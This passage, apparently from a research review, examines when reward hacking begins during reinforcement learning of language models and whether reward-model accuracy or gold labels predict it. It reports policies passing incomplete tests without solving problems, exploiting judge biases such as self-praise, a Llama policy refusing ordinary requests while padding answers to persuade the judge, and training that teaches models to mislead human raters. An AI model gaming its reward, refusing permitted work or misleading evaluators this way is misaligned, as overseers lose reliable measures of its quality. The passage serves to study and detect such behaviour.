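| 40 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 38% | 18% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 120 | 38% | 24% | 8% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 28% | 24% | 24% | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 18% | 18% | 46% | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
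| 240 | 10% | 12% | 62% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

**First rise in disagreement.** The proxy overrates both partial solutions and exploits. Their combined share of answers rises from 4% to 10% by step 40, so onset is at step 40 if it is defined as a rise of 5 percentage points. Stopping then would give up much of the benefit of training, because the gold score can still rise by another 0.15. Such a small rise in disagreement is also hard to tell from chance. With 200 answers per checkpoint, its standard error is about 2.5 points, so a team that checks dozens of checkpoints will occasionally see a rise this large by chance.

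**Widening score gap.** If disagreement is said to begin once the gap between proxy and gold scores has widened by 0.10, onset is at step 80. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that the gap depends on the proxy's units and offset, and suggests also reporting it with the starting gap subtracted. Subtraction removes a constant offset but not a difference in units. If the developers doubled every proxy score, onset would move from step 80 to step 40, even though the proxy would still rank all answers the same way. A wider gap also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since the gold score rises between steps 40 and 120 while the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.20.

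The gold score peaks at step 120, which is when a developer would have wanted to stop. But the curve is nearly flat there, like those that Gao and colleagues fitted. With 200 answers per checkpoint, scores of 0.47 and 0.50 are indistinguishable, and the fall becomes reasonably clear only at step 160. Some runs have no such peak because, as Wahi points out, an exploit can be present from the beginning or can raise the proxy score without changing answer quality.

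Exploits first make up more than half of the answers at step 240. A share that large is clearly not due to chance, but by then the gold score is lower than it was before training.

### Twelve thresholds for a rubric judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) combined a score gap with a count of suspect answers to determine when disagreement began. They added known biases to a judge so they could tell which bias the policy was exploiting.

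The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained either to follow detailed instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) or to answer health questions (HealthBench). A 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. This clean score was the gold label. The proxy score added a bonus of 0.5 to it if a second judge found a particular feature in the answer. The experiments covered four features on each dataset: certain words, a fixed format, a friendly tone and praise of the answer itself.

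Their first signal is the average gap between proxy and clean scores. The clean score cancels out, so the gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that received the bonus. The three gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 therefore correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers.

The second signal is the share of high-scoring answers (those with a proxy score of at least 0.99) that contain the feature. The team used fixed text patterns to count them. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify as high-scoring, so the feature shows up in this group early. The thresholds for the share are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

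The team smoothed the gap and the share over five steps. For each of the 12 pairings of three gap thresholds with four share thresholds, it found the first step at which both signals met their thresholds. It took the most common of these 12 steps as the onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie, and used the earliest and latest as the range.

| Feature and dataset | Onset, in steps | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
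|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Words, HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Words, VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The other two runs, with tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, had no onset. The team suspects these features were too rare in those answers for the policy to discover them in time.

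Onset here means that the feature has become common. Neither signal requires the clean score to fall, so answers could still be improving at onset. In these six runs, though, the clean score leveled off or fell afterward.

The range is widest for the format run because the policy adopted the format slowly. When the team prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

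#### The human check

Five of the paper's authors rated 120 answers from four of the runs, ten each from before, around and after each onset. They judged whether the feature was absent, weak or dominant, without seeing the training step or the score. All five agreed on 85 answers, and pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. People can evidently recognize these features consistently. But the paper doesn't report how the ratings changed across the three periods, so the check provides little evidence about whether the onset dates are right.

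In a separate check on the clean judge, two authors scored answers from 24 steps using the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This error cancels out of the gap, but it could matter when deciding whether quality really fell.

#### Why the onsets differ

The team's explanation is that a policy finds a feature sooner if it already tends to appear in good answers, because training then reinforces the two together. They measured this with an odds ratio, counting an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

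odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers)

If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the feature, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90), or 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers, as self-praise was.

Over the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, as the explanation predicts. Further runs weaken the case for it. The team repeated the HealthBench words run and the VerInstruct format run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and concluded that the pattern held at every bonus size. But at both new sizes the format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), and its onset came more than 180 steps later. Even at the original bonus, the order of the two ratios reverses if they are computed from the first 30 steps. The explanation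 may hold for self-praise, whose ratios are far below the rest. For the other features, how often they appear before training could matter more, which the odds ratio doesn't measure.

In the repeated format runs, onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262 as the bonus grew, but this shift may come from how onset is defined. The measured prevalence of the format reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312, so the policy seems to have learned it equally fast each time. If the team kept the same gap thresholds, a gap of 0.08 would require 27% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0. Onset would then come earlier with a larger bonus even if the policy learned the format no faster. In the repeated words runs, the policy does seem to have learned faster as the bonus grew, since prevalence reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80.

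Developers usually have no clean score to compare with, so the team gave a language-model agent only the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, and let it choose which steps to inspect. The best version's estimates of the six onsets were off by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those, though the estimate there still fell within the range. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

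### A gold peak 64 steps before the labelled onset

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes an experiment with incomplete tests like those in the made-up example. The main policy was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained on competition problems. The proxy score was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, and the gold score came from the complete suite, which was not used in training.

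The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Beigi and colleagues date the onset of sustained hacking later than that peak, to about step 164. They count an answer as a hack if its proxy score is at least 0.8 and its gold score is below 0.1, and they date the onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of answers are hacks.

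Part of the delay comes from the 25% threshold. The gold score starts to fall as soon as the losses from new bad answers outweigh the gains from new good ones. That depends on how fast each group is growing, so it can happen while hacks are still rare.

Another part comes from answers that the definition of a hack leaves out. Some programs, which Beigi and colleagues call "narrow-honest", score at least 0.8 on the proxy but between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete tests. They found that these programs became more common before hacks took over, while solutions that passed both suites became less common. If 20% of answers fall from a gold score of 0.9 to 0.4, the average gold score drops by 0.10 but the hack rate doesn't change.

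The proxy wrongly scores these intermediate answers about as high as complete solutions, so training against it does little to favor the complete ones. The intermediate answers aren't necessarily exploits, since a genuine attempt with a bug in a rare case looks the same. Reporting hacks and other overrated answers separately captures this early disagreement, which a count of hacks alone would miss, without mixing ordinary bugs in with the hacks.

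#### A warning that came after the peak

Beigi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would appear before hacking became frequent. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and what could explain the mismatch. Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of hacks for which the policy earned at least 4 on all three questions.

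This warning score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, those with low, medium and high scores had hack rates of 5%, 18% and 37% twenty steps later. The team describes the 0.35 threshold as descriptive and found the same order of events with nearby thresholds.

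Step 124 is about 24 steps after the gold peak, so quality had already begun to decline. The warning score predicted when hacks would become common, but a developer with the complete tests would have done better to watch the gold score. The warning score is meant for developers without those tests, although the team needed the complete tests to assemble its fixed set of hacks.

The onset of hacking also depended on what the policy had learned before. At about step 180, the team switched a copy of the policy to the gold reward, and its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the proxy, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

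### Earlier fine-tuning data

A few bad examples seen before reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The proxy score is 1 if the tests pass, and the gold score is 1 if the solution is correct. The policy can pass the tests without solving the puzzle, which counts as hacking.

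When the team trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before the same training. They had kept every answer that passed the tests, including about 190 hacks (1.2%). After this fine-tuning, hacking emerged within 100 steps in models that had not learned it before. It peaked at 80% to 90% of answers in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20% in two smaller models and near zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

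As a control, the team removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the gold score reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried with this model. The hacking therefore came from the contaminated examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

They also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. In all three 3-billion-parameter models, hacking began earliest when the share was 10% or 20% and latest when it was 5%. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time whatever the share. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with a 5% share and at 45% to 52% with larger shares. Under the 25% rule from the coding experiment, the Qwen run with a 5% share would have no onset.

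Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, rather than their number. Their fixed-size test can't establish this alone, because raising the proportion of hacks among 2,000 examples also raises their number. The two experiments together give better evidence. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time when about 190 of 15,600 examples were hacks, but about 80% of the time when 100 of 2,000 were.

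In these runs, the gold score plateaued or dropped when hacking began, with no long delay like the one in the coding experiment. The scoring probably explains this. Each answer is either correct or not, so partly correct answers can't lower the gold score before hacking begins. If every correct solution also passes the tests, the score gap equals the hacking rate.

### Prompt order and random seed

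Onset can vary widely even with the same starting policy and the same prompts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. In most of the runs, they count failed attempts to cheat as hacks, along with correct programs that contain an attempt to cheat. Their hacking rate therefore measures the policy's behavior more than disagreement between the proxy and the gold label, since both may accept such a correct program.

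The hacking rate before training didn't determine how soon a policy reached the threshold. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Sampling more answers per prompt made onset earlier, presumably because the policy had more chances to find a rare hack.

The team built a simulator to search for safer prompt orders using little compute. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a batch of outcomes, updates the probabilities for all prompts and repeats. The team fitted the size of these updates to ten real runs of the smaller model.

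They used the simulator to choose four hand-designed prompt orders, then tested them in real training. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. Before onset, the policies also wrote correct programs without hacking slightly more often, a relative gain of 4.7%. Putting easy prompts first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. The team suggests this is because it leaves the hard prompts for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

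Random variation between runs was also large. For each of eight recipes, the team trained the larger model ten times, changing only the random seed, then compared the median onset of five runs with that of the other five. The two medians differed by 23.5% on average. One recipe with a low learning rate showed no difference, probably because its runs never reached the threshold. The team records the final step as the onset for such runs. Among the other seven recipes, the difference ranged from 8.8% with easy prompts first to 44.5% with hack-prone prompts last.

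The simulator's median was off by 11.3%, less than the median of five real runs was. Its error can be smaller because it averages over 100 simulated runs for each recipe, which leaves little random noise in its prediction.

The rubric-judge study has one run for each feature and dataset, so its onsets are noisier than a median of five runs. If its runs vary as much as those five do, the order of the onsets at steps 68, 91 and 116 could easily be chance, but the gap between those three and the self-praise onsets at steps 460 and 478 is too large to be.

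## Whether accuracy measured before training predicts what happens during it

A team can find out when a reward model starts to disagree with gold labels only after training has begun, because it needs gold labels on the policy's answers. Before training, developers usually choose a reward model by its static accuracy. Wang's math experiment gives some support for this practice, since the judges that ranked answers better before training overrated the policy's answers less during it. An experiment with short stories had the opposite result.

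### Two kinds of judge for short stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write fiction, a task where no program can check the answer. Their gold label came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, which they had fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge picked the higher-voted story in 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

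The gold judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the team trained proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Each size had an *answer-only* version, which reads the prompt and both stories and immediately names the better one, and a *reasoning* version, which writes out its reasoning first.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained by online DPO. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, but here the current policy wrote two new stories for each prompt at every step. The judge compared the stories in both orders, and the team dropped the pair if the judge picked a different winner when the order was swapped.

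Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The team used the gold judge's comparisons to give each snapshot of the policy an Elo rating. Ratings are comparable only within one set of comparisons.

At every size, the reasoning judge had higher static accuracy than the answer-only judge. Yet the answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings:

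| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak, in Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the stored comparisons, and each policy comes from a single training run. Four of the eight settings use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges, so the eight results are not fully independent.

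### A proxy rating that rose as the gold rating fell

In a separate comparison, the policy and the judges all had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over those 140 steps, the reasoning judge's own rating of the policy rose by 163 points.

These ratings allow a rough estimate of agreement. A fall of 301 points means that the gold judge should prefer the later story in only about 15% of comparisons between the two snapshots. A rise of 163 points means that the reasoning judge should prefer it in about 72%. Two judges whose preferences differ that much can agree on at most

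1 − (0.72 − 0.15) = 43%

of the pairs. Random noise would not push agreement below 50%, so this points to a real fault relative to the gold judge. The estimate assumes that Elo ratings predict head-to-head results, and it applies to pairs from two different snapshots.

On-policy accuracy remains unknown, and Raychev and colleagues state that it can't be recovered from their ratings. They tried to match the two judges' stored verdicts but didn't use the resulting percentages, because the records showed only which snapshots were compared, not which stories.

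Training the reasoning judge raised its static accuracy from about 60% to 83%. This clearly helped at first, since the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version peaked at only 542. At step 460, though, that policy was slightly ahead of the one using the trained judge, at 542 to 501. This lead means little by itself, because ten steps earlier the same policy trailed 414 to 577.

Four runs that shared one judge provide a stronger argument against relying on static accuracy. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded 460 steps. The judge's static accuracy was the same in all four runs, so it alone could not have predicted when the gold rating would start to fall.

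### Format or training method

The two kinds of judge differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they reason. The team trained the answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct verdict. They trained the reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewards a correct verdict whatever reasoning led to it. The difference between the policies could therefore come from the reasoning, the training method or both.

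Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the judges trained with GRPO may have learned to reason in ways that give the right verdict on human-written stories but fail on the policy's stories. Training answer-only judges with GRPO would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning. The reverse control, a reasoning judge trained by supervised fine-tuning, would be hard to match to the other judges in accuracy, because the one they made reached a static accuracy of only 64.7%. The gold judge was an answer-only model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the answer-only proxies may also share more of its errors than the reasoning proxies do.

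One of their tests avoids the confound by comparing different checkpoints of the same reasoning judge. Its static accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps of judge training and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better policy. This is only one pair of neighboring checkpoints, and the order could change with another random seed.

Two judges with the same error rate can also move the policy in different directions, because how much a reversed label changes the DPO update depends on the pair. Mistakes add up if they all favor the same kind of ending, but largely cancel out if they are scattered. Dropping inconsistent verdicts adds another difference, because the policy then trains on a different subset of pairs for each judge. The team had no measurements of these effects.

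### Accurate scores that are too close together

Online DPO uses only which answer the judge prefers, but most reinforcement learning uses the size of the score. Training can therefore stall when an accurate reward model gives the policy's likely answers nearly the same score, as Razin and colleagues proved. They measure the spread of scores by *reward variance*, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score on that prompt.

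In a simple model of a policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. A small training step changes the weight in proportion to

probability of the answer × (score of the answer − average score)

Suppose the policy can give three answers, and developers have a choice of two reward models:

| Answer | Probability | Gold score | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
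|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 40% | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly. Model 2 puts the bad answer above the fair one, so it correctly ranks only half of the pairs of different answers drawn from the policy. The average score is 0.508 under model 1 and 0.4 under model 2. The good answer's weight grows by its current value, 0.2, times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This growth is 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.0024 under model 1 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 under model 2. With the changes to all three weights included, the average gold score at first rises 21 times as fast under model 2 as under model 1.

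One remedy is to stretch model 1's scores by dividing each model's scores by their spread on the prompt, as Wang did. The gold score then rises about twice as fast under model 1 as under model 2. Razin and colleagues warn that stretching also amplifies the noise in updates based on a limited number of samples. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends.

For any starting policy, there are provably two reward models of the following kinds. One is perfectly accurate, yet the gold score rises arbitrarily slowly under it. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the gold score quickly, because it gives a single good answer a far higher score than everything else. Which of two reward models works better can also provably depend on the starting policy, since scores that separate one policy's likely answers may not separate another's.

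To test this, they trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They varied the share of training prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A larger reward model supplied the gold labels. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
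|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Of the five trained reward models, the one most accurate on other models' answers was the least accurate on the policy's own. Its accuracy on the two sets differed by 17.5 percentage points before any optimization. A developer who saw only the results on other models' answers might have picked it.

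The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the compressed gold scores than on the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of those proxies even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative sign means little, because there were only six proxies and the team had designed one of them to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best with the gain, at 0.94.

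Accuracy mattered more later in training. With longer training against a proxy, the gold score leveled off sooner than it did when training on the gold reward, and it could fall. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score at a smaller KL distance. High variance therefore gives fast progress early in a run, but it doesn't ensure that raising the proxy score will keep raising the gold score. In another test, with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised the proxy score the most, without a matching rise in the gold score.

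### Which mistakes to count

The weight formula also explains how a wrong score can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example in which the best answer has a gold score of 1 and a probability of 5%, a mediocre answer has a gold score of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the remaining answers score −1. The average gold score is 0, so training on the gold score increases the mediocre answer's weight by 0.40 and the best answer's by only 0.05. The policy then gets stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, its weight falls from the start and the best answer's weight grows by 0.095. This error avoids a delay that can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough.

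Other errors hardly matter, because an answer that scores below the policy's average will generally lose probability whatever its exact score. The researchers therefore defined a *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answer's proxy score is below the policy's average.

They then trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination. A separate reward model supplied the gold score. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor of the gain in gold score. But even on the prompts used in training, no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative.

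One of the 13, an InternLM reward model with 1.8 billion parameters, shows why a single accuracy figure predicts little. It ranked 82.8% of the training-prompt pairs correctly, the sixth-best result.

| Policy | Gold gain with the InternLM reward model | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
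| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

With the OLMo policy, this reward model gave the largest gain of any, by a small margin. With the smaller Llama policy, the gold score collapsed, and in a separate check a GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's only 0.9% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the collapse either, since it ranked the reward model near the middle for that policy.

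Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, was a worse predictor and correlated negatively with the gain in gold score. The reward model with the highest accuracy, 73.9%, produced a gain 24% to 28% below the best for three of the four policies and 6% below for the other. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, 38.7%, was among the best three for three of the four policies.

This result reflects the benchmark's prompts and answers more than its official scores, because the researchers replaced its labels with those of their gold model. A correlation based on 13 reward models is also imprecise. For the larger Llama policy, the published numbers give about −0.24, which is compatible with no relation. The InternLM model's accuracy of only 46.7% on the benchmark would have been a useful warning.

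### What a static score is still good for

Static accuracy is most useful for best-of-n. Compressed scores do no harm there, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance.

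For reinforcement learning, a benchmark score mainly helps to rule out poor reward models. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that low scores roughly predicted poor results. When the reward model suited the policy, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good performance. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. The study used the best checkpoint from each run, so its results show how good a policy can get with a given reward model, but not how long training can safely continue.

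A high score does not guarantee a good policy, even though a low score is a warning. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained against one kept improving while the policy trained against the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy, though the scores tracked the quality of reward models overall. Reward model size was a better guide in that paper. A 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer lengths much more stable than a 7-billion-parameter one, whose policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Larger judges usually produced better policies in the story experiment too, although the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

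Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, there is a limit to how far the policy trained against it can fall short of the best possible one. But a reward model whose error is low, though not that low, can still produce a policy that falls far short, mainly because optimization changes which answers the policy gives.

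Developers can learn more from a test before training if they use the prompts planned for the run and sample answers from the starting policy. They can also compute the reward variance from these samples without more labels. A short trial run with gold labels at several checkpoints would show how the proxy ranks the answers that training against it produces, which no test of the starting policy can measure.

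## Whether the gold label can be trusted late in training

A trial run with gold labels helps only if the labels are still correct at the late checkpoints, and every agreement curve relies on this too. But a policy that has moved far from its starting point may write answers that are harder to judge. The gold labeler then makes more mistakes, and measured accuracy can fall even though the proxy is no worse. The policy may also write answers that mislead the gold labeler in the same way as the proxy, in which case measured accuracy can hold steady while the proxy fails.

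### Unrelated mistakes in the labels

Suppose the proxy ranks a share a of pairs correctly, the gold label is wrong on a share e, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Proxy and label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If 20% of the gold labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 75% is measured as 65%, and a true accuracy of 60% is measured as 56%. The 15-point fall then looks like a 9-point fall, which would be missed if onset were defined as a 10-point fall. If the error rate e is known and constant, an experimenter can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2e.

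The correction fails if e, the share of wrong labels, changes during training. If e rises from 20% to 30% while the proxy's true accuracy stays at 75%, its measured accuracy drops from 65% to 60%. The proxy seems to have gotten worse, but the drop comes from labelers having more difficulty.

Labels may have become less reliable during training in OpenAI's 2020 summary experiment. If two labelers independently mislabel the same fraction e of pairs, they agree on 1 − 2e(1 − e) of them. Labelers' agreement fell from 70.8% before PPO to 60.4% after it, which under this assumption implies that wrong labels rose from 18% to 27%. Corrected for these errors, the large reward model's accuracy fell from 81% to 77%, about half the measured fall of 7.4 points. The correction is very rough because the 60.4% comes from only about 70 pairs. Moving that figure by one standard error either way puts the corrected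 accuracy after PPO anywhere from 72% to 91%, so these labels can't show whether the reward model's true accuracy fell at all.

### Mistakes that the proxy and the gold label share

Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they count as agreement. Suppose that late in training, a fifth of the pairs contain an answer that causes both the same proxy and the gold label to be wrong. Out of every 100 pairs, the two agree on all 20 of these. They agree on 52 of the other 80, the same rate as before, which brings the total to 72.

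| | Before training | Late, mistakes unrelated | Late, a fifth of pairs mislead both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's true accuracy | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Gold label's true accuracy | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Measured accuracy | 65% | 56% | 72% |

In the last column the proxy has lost 15 points of true accuracy and the measurement shows a gain of 7.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A stronger gold model may therefore share more mistakes with other strong models.

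High agreement between gold models, such as the 91% between the two in the 2026 test, doesn't show that the gold label can be trusted late in training either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating error from agreement usually assume that models make independent mistakes, and fail when models share them. The labeler calculation above has the same weakness.

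### A gold score that kept rising

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge to score answers from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 proxies on about 164,000 of the judge's scores, then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the proxies for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored each checkpoint on 1,000 held-out prompts.

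Some proxies gave a score immediately. Policies trained against these followed the familiar pattern, in which the proxy score climbed toward 9 and the gold score eventually fell. Other proxies reasoned before scoring, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. For policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of these, the gold score kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster.

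The team inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama policy, which consistently refused ordinary requests and added text meant to convince a judge that the refusal was right. The gold judge was already instructed to mark down answers designed to win a high score, and the team rewrote its instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it. Someone who saw only the curves would wrongly conclude that reasoning judges had solved overoptimization.

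A second judge, GPT-4.1, did no better. It compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts. It preferred the Llama policy's creative writing about 90% of the time, which placed this 8-billion-parameter model above several much stronger ones. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86% on them and 91% on creative writing. The Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the trick didn't transfer equally well from every policy. Both judges come from OpenAI, so this is a weak test of whether a judge from another developer would have detected the trick.

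The proxies' agreement with the gold judge before policy training did not predict the later problems. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Proxy judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
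| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than a point, yet their gold curves went in opposite directions. The team concluded that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. A less favorable explanation also fits the results. A proxy that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, and a policy that finds answers that fool the proxy will then fool the gold judge too. In that case the falling curves are more trustworthy, because the gold judge could still detect the policy's failures in those runs.

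The study has no human ratings and no gold model from another developer, so it can't show which of these readings is correct. It also doesn't report how common the refusals were at each checkpoint, so some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement. Counting the refusals every hundred steps would have shown whether they account for the sharp rise.

### People as the gold label

Anyone who read those answers would have seen the problem, but people have trouble with subtler errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to catch. (They are not the Wen and colleagues who compared ten reward models.) They asked people to judge answers whose correctness was known, so they could check human verdicts, which other studies use as gold labels, against an answer key.

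In the first task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so raters could not check an argument against the whole text. In the second task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. For each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions, written before and after training, without knowing which policy had written them. They were paid more for correct verdicts.

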